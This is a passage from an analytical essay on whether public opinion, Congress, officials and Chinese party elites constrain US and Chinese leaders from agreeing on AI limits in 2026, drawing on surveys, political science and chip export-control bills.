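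Chinese respondents, like Americans, were least conciliatory about chips. Asked for the best response to American limits on chip exports, 40 per cent chose restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. Another 35 per cent chose investing in China's own chip industry, 21 per cent chose getting round the limits through third countries, and 4 per cent chose negotiation. This suggests there is little popular demand in China for trading AI commitments for chips, although respondents were choosing among alternatives, so the other 96 per cent did not necessarily oppose talks. Bessent's decision to keep export controls out of the incident talks avoided the subject on which both publics are most combative.

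Chinese citizens may also feel less need for a limit on AI. In a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman, 54 per cent of people in China embraced greater use of AI, against 17 per cent in the United States (Semafor, *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'*, 2025). On Putnam's account, people accept fewer agreements when they are less afraid of having none. The Chinese public could therefore be harder to persuade than the American public, which would count against premise 4 if Chinese opinion constrained Chinese leaders as American opinion constrains presidents.

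Some educated Chinese connect AI safety with international cooperation. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that only about a quarter of the students surveyed thought AI would develop safely regardless of how much China and the United States cooperated. Students at leading universities are not typical of the country, but some of them will later run its ministries and AI companies.

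### How far to trust answers given under censorship

Chinese respondents may hide their opinions, because criticising the government can get them into trouble and they cannot be sure who will read their answers. Censorship also affects honest answers, because it controls what people know. Someone who has read for years that Washington wants to hold China back may sincerely call the United States a threat.

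If Chinese respondents conceal their views, polls overstate agreement with official policy, and the leadership may face more discontent than anyone can measure. If respondents sincerely believe what state media have taught them, the polls are accurate, but the government may be able to change their views by changing what those media say. In that case, a Chinese majority for retaliation would constrain Beijing less than an equally large American majority would constrain Washington.

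Beijing publicly supports international cooperation on AI, so cautious Chinese respondents would probably say that the two countries have common interests in technology. The 68 per cent figure may therefore overstate how many believe this. The official line also treats American pressure as a threat, so cautious respondents could safely agree with that too.

Some answers in the Carter Center survey suggest that Chinese respondents were not just repeating official positions. Asked whether China should restrict Americans living there in response to American visa policy, 40 per cent wanted to match Washington, 32 per cent wanted no change and 28 per cent wanted to welcome more Americans. Only 42 per cent of the wealthiest respondents, a small group, called the United States a threat. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that Yawei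 Liu, one of the survey's authors, argued that the findings show varied and lively opinion. But people who speak freely about visas may still guard their answers about a decision that Xi has personally made.

Fear of answering honestly distorts experiments less than ordinary polls. In the tariff study, the researchers asked about the country's handling of the dispute rather than the leader's, to make the question less sensitive. They also assigned the versions at random. If fear adds ten points to approval in every version, subtracting one version's approval from another's removes those ten points. The 9-point fall in Chinese approval when the United States gave back half is therefore more trustworthy than the initial level of 76 per cent.

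For the same reason, the tariff study cannot show that Chinese citizens are more willing to reciprocate than Americans, even though 77 to 84 per cent of Chinese respondents approved of reciprocating, compared with 67 to 72 per cent of Americans. Some of that difference may reflect caution among Chinese respondents. Fear can also shrink the differences between versions, if some people say they approve of whatever their government does. Party members in the study did this, and their answers would look the same whether they were loyal, careful or indifferent to the terms. Experiments on how Chinese citizens react when their government backs down in a crisis have the same problem.

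## How Congress and the president's own party limit an AI deal with China

Few Americans seem likely to change their vote over an AI agreement with China. Premise 3 could still be true of senators, cabinet members, generals and leading figures in the president's party. These insiders follow the subject closely and can hurt a president long before the next election.

### Why insiders can matter more than voters

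Elizabeth Saunders, one of the three political scientists who modelled the ratification premium, argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that elites restrain American presidents' decisions to use force more than the public does. She studies wars from Korea to Iraq and Afghanistan, and finds that the main restraint comes from legislators, military leaders and the president's own senior officials. The usual view is that democratic leaders are careful about war because voters can remove them.

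Unlike voters, legislators control money and laws, and officials and officers can carry out a policy eagerly or slowly. All of them know more than the public does and can warn it when something is going wrong. A president therefore bargains with them before acting, perhaps by changing the policy, giving way on another issue or appointing someone the critics trust.

Saunders argues that this bargaining is harder on doves than on hawks. A dovish president who declines to fight confirms critics' suspicions of weakness, which they can use against the rest of the president's programme, so sending some troops may look politically safer. In May 1964 President Lyndon Johnson privately told an adviser that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for. He escalated the war the next year, partly because he feared that hawks in Congress would turn on him and on his domestic legislation. Saunders uses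 the term "dove's curse" for the way dovish leaders get stuck in wars that they fight hard enough to quiet their critics but not hard enough to win. For hawkish presidents, the problem is that too few insiders stop them from starting reckless wars.

Saunders's theory implies that a dovish president would avoid an AI deal with China or pair it with tough measures, while a hawkish one would have more freedom to make one. The theory needs some adjustment for AI, since a president needs the armed forces to fight a war but could sign many AI commitments without them. AI companies, which Saunders had no reason to study, would matter much more.

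Trump has a hawkish record on China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* credits him with doing more than any other president to start separating the two economies. Saunders would expect insiders to restrain a hawkish president least, so Trump's 2026 talks with Xi test how much power insiders have even over a president like him.

### From the Beijing visit to the Washington summit

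Before Trump flew to Beijing in May, two policy institutes advised him to talk about AI but commit to very little. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, recommended signing nothing and cited two earlier treaties as warnings. Five powers limited their battleship tonnage in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. When Japan left the system in 1934 and built freely, the others had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest germ-weapon programmes in history.

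R Street thought AI would be even harder to police, because an honest research programme looks the same as a dishonest one and AI has no equivalent of tonnage. The second point is too strong, because inspectors could count advanced chips and large data centres, even though a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. The institute did not object to crisis channels, voluntary norms or continuous dialogue.

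In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, called for a dialogue confined to safety and combined with much tighter export controls. He recalled that Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 dialogue, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States and thought it would accept no real limits while it hoped to catch up. If tighter controls widened the gap to 18 or 24 months, he argued, Beijing would start to fear American models and want to limit them. He did not explain why the United States would still accept limits once it was that far ahead.

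After the visit, three senators gave Semafor their views on the planned talks. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them and hoped for "some kind of international agreement." Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, saw no path to cooperation for the moment and expected the talks to lead to theft of intellectual property. Three senators are a tiny sample, but the most supportive was from Trump's own party and the most skeptical was from the opposition.

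Trump's own officials may have been a bigger obstacle. According to Axios, China hawks in the administration worked to undercut the case for better relations in the weeks before the visit. The State and Treasury departments sanctioned Chinese firms over their dealings with Iran. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. There were other obvious reasons for some of these measures, since three of the sanctioned firms had supplied satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. The visit still went ahead and led to an AI dialogue.

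By June the resistance was broader. *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?* (Seth, 2026) reports that Trump had shocked his political base by defending Chinese students and Chinese-linked purchases of farmland, and by calling espionage something both countries do. David Meale, a former second-ranking diplomat at the American embassy in Beijing, said that turning this goodwill into policy would "run up against a deeply institutionalised Washington consensus on China risk." If most of the people who draft and enforce the rules are hawks, a president can speak warmly about China while his government keeps tightening restrictions on it, whether or not he fears political punishment.

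Advice before the September summit was also cautious. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Harding (2026) urged Trump to reject any agreement that weakened chip controls and to doubt guardrails that nobody could verify or enforce. He also pointed to signs that China was not keeping its May promises to buy American aircraft and farm goods. Kevin Allison of the Center for European Policy Analysis expected "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" at best, according to Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) in *AI Safety*, and the summit produced something close to that. His colleague Emily Otto saw more common ground, because she thought both countries would try frantically to stop an AI system that was improving itself out of control.

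Democrats criticized Trump as too soft on China. The day before the summit, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race," according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Schumer was referring to chips. Trump's administration had licensed sales of the H200 in May, and Schumer wanted votes on bills to tighten export controls. Senator Andy Kim, who joined him at the news conference, had been open to AI talks in May but also sponsored one of the chip bills. He could therefore support talking to China about AI while opposing the sale of chips to it.

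If both parties take a hard line on a subject, the opposition can accuse even a hawk of going soft. Such attacks are a problem for the theory that hawks have an advantage in making conciliatory deals.

Republicans complained mainly about ceremony and Taiwan. Talcott and Mueller (2026) reported in *Xi's visit met with Republican criticism* that Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, gave a floor speech implying that Trump should not be hosting Xi. Four other Republican senators wrote a letter about Taiwan. A person close to the White House thought it "weird" to lavish praise on the leader of America's biggest adversary. The White House replied that Trump was returning Xi's hospitality. The article appeared before the two governments published the AI items, though Bessent had already proposed the alert system to Chinese officials.

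*Lawmakers raise concerns about China as Trump hosts Chinese President Xi* (Reed, 2026) reports that members of both parties asked after the visit what it had achieved. Many Republicans had expected Trump to put pressure on Xi, according to ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026). Their reaction was that Trump had got too little, and they may have been indifferent to the AI dialogue itself.

### What the midterm elections changed

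Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The effects observers noticed were mostly the opposite of what we would expect if voters and insiders punish concessions to China. If they do, Trump should have been most careful before the vote, when Republicans could still lose seats, or after it, when his party had reason to blame him.

Before the elections, Trump had a strong reason to keep relations with China calm. China had restricted exports of rare earths during the 2025 trade war, and Axios judged that he could not risk another economic shock in an election year. He also had a reason to seek deals after the elections. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that selling more farm goods to China could help Trump at home after Republican losses in agricultural states (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes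 linger*). Chen thought farm trade would be much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Voters' concerns about prices and exports can therefore push a president to cooperate with China even when insiders oppose cooperation on technology.

The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after Shenzhen went further than the September texts and came 16 days after his party's defeat. Biden had made the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons 11 days after the Democrats lost the 2024 election. Both promises came during the annual Asia-Pacific summit, which is usually held in November. That explains the timing at least as well as the possibility that leaders find such promises easier when the next election is far away or they are about to leave office.

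The elections had a clearer effect on Congress. Roll Call reported in September that the annual defence bill, which carried the chip controls, was stalled until after the elections. From January 2027 Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and which bills to take up. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts counted Washington's changing politics, new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the improvement in relations. Given what Schumer said in September, a Democratic Congress is unlikely to be more lenient on chip controls. Its attitude to an AI safety agreement is harder to predict, since more Democratic than Republican voters think AI is developing too fast.

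### Chip controls in the defence bill

Legislation is the strongest tool that Trump's critics have used so far. Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces, every year for more than half a century. Members attach other measures to it because a president is reluctant to veto the whole bill. In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures on chips. Chow (2026) reported China's protest in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

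The terms below come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200. The last column lists what each bill would stop a president from offering Beijing in return for AI commitments.

| Bill | What it would do | Offer it would rule out or restrict |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Better chips, or access to them through foreign data centres |
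| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Looser checks on where chips end up |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving their governments 150 days to align their own controls | Easier access to chipmaking machines |

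Support for the bills crosses party lines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, Roll Call reported. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the equipment bill with another Republican and two Democrats, Schumer and Kim.

A trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the defence package, arguing that it would make foreign customers distrust American products. The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf. Negotiators then softened the rules on servicing so that companies would need American permission rather than face an outright ban.

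Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed and said the text of the defence package could appear within days. As of 5 December, both chambers still had to pass the package and Trump had to sign it before the measures could become law.

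His administration had meanwhile acted on its own. The November rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are. The AI Overwatch Act covers similar ground, but a rule is much easier for a president to bargain with than a statute. The Commerce Department made the rule and can withdraw it, so a president could offer to relax it in exchange for something from Beijing. He could not do that with a statute unless Congress had given him power to waive it.

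The 30-day review would be a weaker constraint than the ban. Congress normally blocks executive decisions of this kind with a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

Congress can defy a president when both parties agree, as it did twice under Trump. In 2017 it passed sanctions on Russia by 98 to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House. The law let Congress review any attempt by Trump to relax the sanctions, and he signed it despite calling it seriously flawed. In December 2020 he vetoed the defence bill, and Congress overrode the veto. Both times, many Republicans voted against the wishes of a president their voters admired.

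The three chip bills would still let a president agree to an incident channel, a rule on military AI or even a limit on training, but they would take away much of what China might want in return. Bessent had already kept export controls out of the incident talks, so the bills would have little effect on small commitments. But Beijing would probably ask for something valuable in return for a training limit, because it would be giving up its chance to catch up. By Schelling's reasoning, such laws might win Washington better terms, but they would prevent a deal if Beijing would accept only chips in return.

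### Hearings, money and ratification

Hearings let legislators punish an administration without passing anything. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more than three hours about chips reaching China, and he acknowledged that smuggling was taking place. Huang had resigned in November after reports of a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, and returned to the job within two weeks. He disputes that description of the person. Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank.

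The committee then authorised a subpoena for Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the chip controls (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Lutnick had withdrawn from an earlier public hearing before agreeing to testify on 17 December, the date given in CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026).

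Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the Lutnick subpoena, and nobody objected aloud, according to *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* (Faisal, 2026). Tillis did not run again in 2026, so Trump cannot threaten him by backing a rival in a primary. Republicans who want another term have more to lose by opposing him, and their silence about his China policy may reflect caution rather than approval.

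Congress can also refuse to fund diplomacy, as it has done with scientific exchanges with China. Since 2011, spending laws have barred NASA from bilateral work with China without special permission. The first of these laws also covered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but its director, John Holdren, met Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use its control of spending to stop the president's chosen representative from conducting diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that Holdren's office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings.

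A similar clause could bar American agencies from staffing the AI incident channel or exchanging testing methods with China. The president would probably claim that the Constitution protects the talks, as Obama's lawyers did, but experts from the laboratories and agencies might stay away while the dispute lasted. Withholding money threatens an agreement that needs inspectors and technical staff more than it threatens a joint statement.

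Congress's best-known way to block an international agreement is to refuse ratification, but this has played no part so far because neither Trump nor Biden has submitted an AI agreement with China. Congress can also constrain political commitments, which don't require ratification. In 2015 it passed a law that made Obama submit the Iran nuclear deal for review before he could lift sanctions that Congress had imposed. Opponents then won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the number they needed to end debate, and the deal went ahead. The 42 remaining senators were enough to protect the deal under the review law, whereas Obama would have needed 67 to approve it as a treaty.

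### Little resistance, or resistance that worked in advance

Trump met Xi three times in 2026, started an AI dialogue and let Bessent publicize an understanding on military AI. Congress stopped none of this. Lawmakers and the president's party may be a weak constraint, at least on a president with a hawkish record. Or the administration may have offered only what critics would tolerate. Defenders of audience-cost theory similarly argue that leaders rarely make empty threats because they expect to be punished at home for backing down.

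Trump's behaviour on other subjects supports the first reading. He licensed H200 sales that leading members of both parties disliked. He called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip," and a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion in September, according to Harding. These decisions angered the people who would object to a bold AI agreement, on subjects they cared about more, so he was probably not avoiding a firmer AI text out of fear. In 2025, the White House also helped Nvidia remove an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill.

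The second reading also has some direct support. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Trump had been ready to discuss selling a Blackwell chip to China when he met Xi in South Korea, but that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials persuaded him not to. Insiders changed an American offer before it reached Beijing, much as Saunders would expect. The public record contains no comparable episode about a limit on AI itself.

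Several other explanations for why the AI commitments are small don't involve looking weak at home, and they lead to different expectations.

| Why the commitments are small | What should follow if this is the main reason |
|---|---|
| The president fears insiders | He drops terms after sounding out senators or advisers, and accepts more when a trusted hawk endorses them |
| Washington cannot verify compliance | It accepts tighter limits as inspection improves |
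| Washington wants to keep its lead | It refuses even an equal limit that inspectors can check, and becomes more willing if the lead disappears |
| The president opposes AI regulation | He rejects similar limits at home, where China gains nothing from them |
| Beijing wants little | American officials propose or announce more than China will confirm |

The last two explanations fit the events of 2026 best. Trump opposes strong regulation of AI, so he has his own reason not to promise China that he will restrict American companies, whether or not Congress is hostile. American officials also described more ambitious results on testing and military AI than the Chinese government confirmed. Even if Bessent exaggerated, his willingness to publicize those results is evidence that fear of American hawks was not the main limit.

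Doubts about verification explain only part of the record. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, even though neither country can check whether the other does. Distrust seems to matter when keeping a promise would put one country at a disadvantage if the other cheated. R Street, McGuire and Harding had this kind of promise in mind, and a limit on AI training is one example.

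The wish to stay ahead is hard to separate from the fear of looking weak, because a hawkish senator would attack a president for giving up the lead. But an official who wanted to keep the lead for its own sake would argue against an equal limit even if no senator would ever hear of it. McGuire's advice reads like this kind of argument, since he justifies a larger lead by its effect on Beijing and barely mentions American politics.

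The constraint is easier to see on chips. Trump's allies in Congress kept the GAIN AI Act out of the 2025 defence bill, but a year later Republican chairmen were helping to put a stricter measure into the 2026 one. The Nvidia scandal may have moved them more than the summits did. It is also unclear how far they were defying the president, because the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that legislators were seeking his consent in early December. If he gives it willingly, Congress is writing his policy into law, but if he signs only because the defence bill must pass, his own party will have forced him to give up something he could have offered Beijing.

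The elite half of premise 3 therefore holds for transfers of technology but looks weak for talks, alert channels and statements of principle. Nobody has tested it on a training limit. A dovish president could face far more trouble over the same commitments. Republicans who grumbled about Xi's welcome in September had reason to hold back, because they were criticising the leader of their own party, who could end their careers. They would have no such reason if a Democrat announced a vague understanding with Xi about military AI and could not produce a text.

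## How much freedom China's leaders have to accept an unpopular deal

If Xi signed an AI agreement that many Chinese disliked, no opposition party could hold hearings on it, attach conditions to the defence budget or promise to cancel it. According to premise 4, the leadership of a one-party state therefore suffers less political damage from conceding. Whether that is true depends on citizens, who cannot vote Xi out but can protest, and on senior officials, who could in principle remove him.

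### What a leader gains from having no opposition

If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power that a company may use to train a model, an American president's party would have to defend the cap at the next election, while China's leaders would not. The Communist Party does hold a congress every five years to choose its senior leaders, and the next is due in 2027. A deal that looked humiliating would be most awkward in the months before a congress. But the officials competing for those posts need Xi's approval, so they are in a much weaker position than voters to oppose a deal.

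Xi also would not have to make concessions to get a deal ratified, as Obama did to win senators' votes for New START, because no Chinese legislator could demand them. China has accepted lopsided settlements under this system. In 2002 it settled for about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed from Tajikistan, and no Chinese party could win votes by demanding the rest. But few Chinese people cared much about that mountainous land, and many more care about AI.

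Chinese companies would also struggle to oppose a cap. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, points out that courts, companies, journalists and campaign groups all influence American AI policy, while in China the state sets the terms. Chinese founders have seen the state act against executives who appear too independent. When Meta tried to buy the AI company Manus, the authorities stopped Manus's executives from leaving the country during an investigation and then blocked the sale.

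Because it controls the news, the government could present the cap as a Chinese initiative and delete posts that called it surrender. According to Wang, censors have already removed articles asking whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world. State media can also help the government change its position. In one experiment, researchers showed Chinese respondents real television reports on issues where official policy had changed. One report, from July 2017, conveyed the foreign ministry's support for settling South China Sea disputes in a way that benefited both China and the Philippines. Viewers moved towards the new official position whatever their earlier leanings, and the researchers could still detect the change up to 48 hours later.

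Censorship hides from China's leaders how many people would object to a deal. Like Edelman's survey, a KPMG survey that Wang cites found Chinese respondents far more positive about AI than Americans were. Wang warns against taking this acceptance at face value, since people who worry about AI have few safe ways to organise.

Secrecy could also help China's leaders accept an unpopular deal. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent described an understanding on military AI that did not appear in Xinhua's account. Beijing could go further with a training cap by telling AI companies about it privately and punishing anyone who disclosed it. But an American president would have to explain the cap to Congress and to American companies. Some of that information would reach China, so Xi could keep the concession quiet only as long as Washington did.

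Xi could stay in office long enough for the benefits of an AI limit to appear. He has led the party since 2012, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. An American president might take the blame for an AI limit and leave office before anyone saw the benefits. But Xi cannot blame a predecessor for China's AI policy. In 2017 his own government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and an AI limit that preserved the American lead would look like a retreat from that goal.

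### When officials can punish an autocrat

In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks, who later ran the Arctic experiments with Michaela Mattes, argued that most autocrats are more vulnerable to punishment at home than scholars had assumed. She was writing about audience costs, which make a leader's threat more credible if people at home can punish him for abandoning it, if they think backing down is worse than never having made the threat, and if foreign governments can see that he is vulnerable. These conditions can hold without elections, because a politburo or a group of generals can also end a leader's career.

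Officials who want to move against a leader find it hard to coordinate. Anyone who acts alone will probably go to prison, so each wants to be sure that enough others will join. Weeks compared this to the stag hunt, a game in which each hunter can catch a rabbit alone but needs the others to catch a stag.

A simple formula shows what makes a challenge more or less likely. Let *S* be what an official gains if the leader falls, *F* what the official loses if the plot fails, and *L* the value of staying out of it. Joining makes sense only if the chance that the plot succeeds is greater than

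(L + F) / (S + F)

With invented values of S = 10, F = 5 and L = 4, an official needs to think the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the leader controls the secret police and can punish failure ten times as severely, so that F = 50, the required chance rises to 90 per cent. It also rises to 90 per cent if F stays at 5 but S falls to 5 because the official owes his career to the leader and would lose much of it if the leader fell. Weeks thought the two conditions that mattered most were whether the leader personally controls the security services and whether he controls appointments.

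Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962, did not control the secret police (the KGB) or other top officials well enough to stay in power. The officials who removed him in 1964 secured the KGB's support first, and nearly all of the top officials kept their jobs afterwards. Kim Il Sung of North Korea was in a much stronger position. He once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and he gave relatives powerful posts.

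Like Schultz, Weeks looked at how often the targets of threats responded with force. Using military disputes between 1946 and 1999, she estimated the rate for different kinds of government, holding other conditions constant.

| Government making the threat | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | 27% |
| Single-party state | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
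| Personal ruler | 48% |

Other governments seem to have taken threats from single-party states as seriously as threats from democracies. Threats from personal rulers clearly fared worse than those from established democracies, while the difference for military regimes could be chance. This is indirect evidence about whether officials punish their own leaders, since Weeks measured only how foreign governments reacted.

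Her results concern threats, whereas premise 4 concerns concessions. But officials who can remove a leader for a failed bluff can also remove him for a bad deal, and he may lose his liberty as well as his job. A party chief with strong colleagues might therefore find an unpopular AI agreement as dangerous as an American president would. Premise 4 is more plausible for personal rulers.

### How far Xi has escaped his colleagues

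Under the scheme Weeks used, China was a single-party state in the decades after Mao's death. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led the party before Xi, shared power with colleagues, some of whom they had not chosen, and both eventually handed over their posts.

Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022 and filled the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, with allies. One of them, Cai Qi, runs Xi's office and sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Three months later the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia.

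By both of Weeks's tests, China has moved a long way towards personal rule, even though the party's institutions survive. Officials who have watched these purges know what would happen to them if they challenged the leader and failed. But the purges may also be a sign that he has reason to fear his generals, including some he promoted himself. Outsiders have little evidence to choose between the two readings, but on either reading, officers who might have organised resistance to an arms agreement have lost their posts.

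Xi is thus probably freer than Hu was to accept an AI limit that other senior officials dislike. By Schelling's reasoning, that freedom weakens his bargaining position. It may also leave him badly informed, because subordinates who fear him may not tell him that a deal is flawed or that Chinese AI models are more dangerous than he thinks.

An autocrat who is free to make concessions is also free to refuse them. In Goldfien's theory, this freedom helps peace only when the autocrat is a dove. Xi is not obviously a dove, and in 2026 he confirmed less about AI than the Americans announced.

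### What Chinese citizens hold against their government

Chinese citizens object when their government backs down, though the circumstances matter a great deal. Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015. Out of concern for China's international reputation, respondents strongly disapproved when the government failed to act on a threat or commitment. Tomz found a similar objection to empty threats among Americans.

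For *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two survey experiments between October 2015 and March 2016 about China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and the other reminded some respondents of real events. Approval of the government fell when it explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, but rose when it did nothing after vague threats. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success, and when respondents read about China's humiliation by foreign powers between the 1840s and the 1940s.

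These findings suggest that Chinese leaders can talk tough about American technology policy and still compromise, as long as they avoid specific ultimatums. A promise that China would never let foreigners limit its AI would be harder to abandon than a warning of unspecified countermeasures.

The government cannot control everything that makes it look weak. *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss, 2016) describes related work with Dafoe in which reminders of American defiance raised disapproval of the Chinese government. One reminder was that American B-52 bombers had flown through an air zone China had declared over the East China Sea. The survey was running when the US Navy sent ships through waters China claims, on 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016, and approval dipped after each patrol. An American official who boasted about winning a concession on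 AI might hurt Xi's standing in a similar way.

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) provides the most direct evidence on concessions. In a 2015 experiment, Chinese respondents read about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which their leader made concessions. The study compared approval of a leader who simply conceded with approval of one who added a justification or conceded under particular circumstances. The last column below applies each approach to AI.

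| What accompanied the concession | Effect on approval | A possible equivalent for an AI limit |
|---|---|---|
| A pledge to use economic sanctions instead of force | Higher | Accepting the limit while keeping controls on rare earths |
| An appeal to China's peaceful identity | Higher | Presenting China as a responsible AI power |
| The cost of conflict to China's development | Higher | Warning that an AI disaster would set the economy back |
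| Acceptance of United Nations mediation | Higher | Letting a UN body propose the terms |
| American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks | Accepting the limit under American pressure |

Chinese leaders who want to concede therefore have several ways to soften the reaction. The result supports premise 4 less than it might seem to, because democratic leaders can justify concessions too. Kennedy's plan to have the United Nations propose the missile trade relied on the same idea as the mediation version, and the Americans in Gottfried and Trager's study also disliked settlements that followed a threat. A survey report quoted in The Star describes the Chinese public as "ready to deal but not back down," and people in both countries seem to mind yielding to pressure more than compromising.

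Some of the justifications would be harder to use for an AI deal. A leader can easily argue that avoiding a war protects China's development, but a cap on training would slow development in an industry the state has told everyone to support. Public enthusiasm for mediation may also depend on whether people expect to win. About 60 per cent of the respondents Weiss describes thought international arbitration of China's territorial disputes would bring at least a partial victory, and most supported arbitration. When a tribunal ruled for the Philippines in July 2016, Beijing declared the ruling "null and void."

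Quek and Johnston's findings also count against McGuire's proposal to tighten chip controls until Beijing wants limits. They conclude that increasing the pressure on China to back down could leave its leaders less free to do so. Chip controls are not military threats, so Chinese people may react to them less strongly. But if an agreement followed years of openly coercive controls, Xi would have trouble presenting it as his own choice.

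All these experiments measure approval, and Chinese citizens may hide what they think. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports a test of this using list experiments. Respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, and half of them see a list with an extra, sensitive statement. If respondents agree with an average of 2.0 statements on the shorter list and 2.6 on the longer one, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party, but the list experiments produced estimates of between 50 and 70 per cent. They also suggested that fear of repression kept about 40 per cent of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

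Because Chinese citizens cannot vote Xi out, their disapproval harms him only if they act on it or officials use it against him. Fear makes both less likely, which favours premise 4. But fear also means the leadership cannot be sure how many people would join a protest if it became safe to do so.

### Nationalist protest that Beijing can allow or stop

Protests against foreign countries are among the safer kinds in China because participants can claim to be supporting their government. They are still dangerous for the leadership, since the crowd may turn on officials who seem weak. According to Weiss's research, this danger makes such protests useful in diplomacy. If the government lets people march, conceding becomes riskier, and foreign diplomats can see the added risk. If it stops the protests early, it somewhat damages its patriotic reputation but keeps its room to compromise and shows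 that it wants to calm the dispute.

One study compared two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999, American aircraft in a NATO operation bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Beijing allowed large protests outside American diplomatic buildings. In April 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet, and the Chinese pilot died. This time the authorities prevented protests. The study found that Beijing's decisions to allow or prevent protests affected how determined American officials believed China to be.

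Beijing has often restrained nationalist protests since then. Weiss reports that police stepped in when people tried to protest against the Philippines in 2012, and suppressed anti-Vietnamese demonstrations in 2014 even though rioters in Vietnam had killed several Chinese workers. Although the government had encouraged patriotic anger in the media, police reportedly stood outside the Philippine embassy in Beijing after the tribunal's ruling in 2016, and no protest took place.

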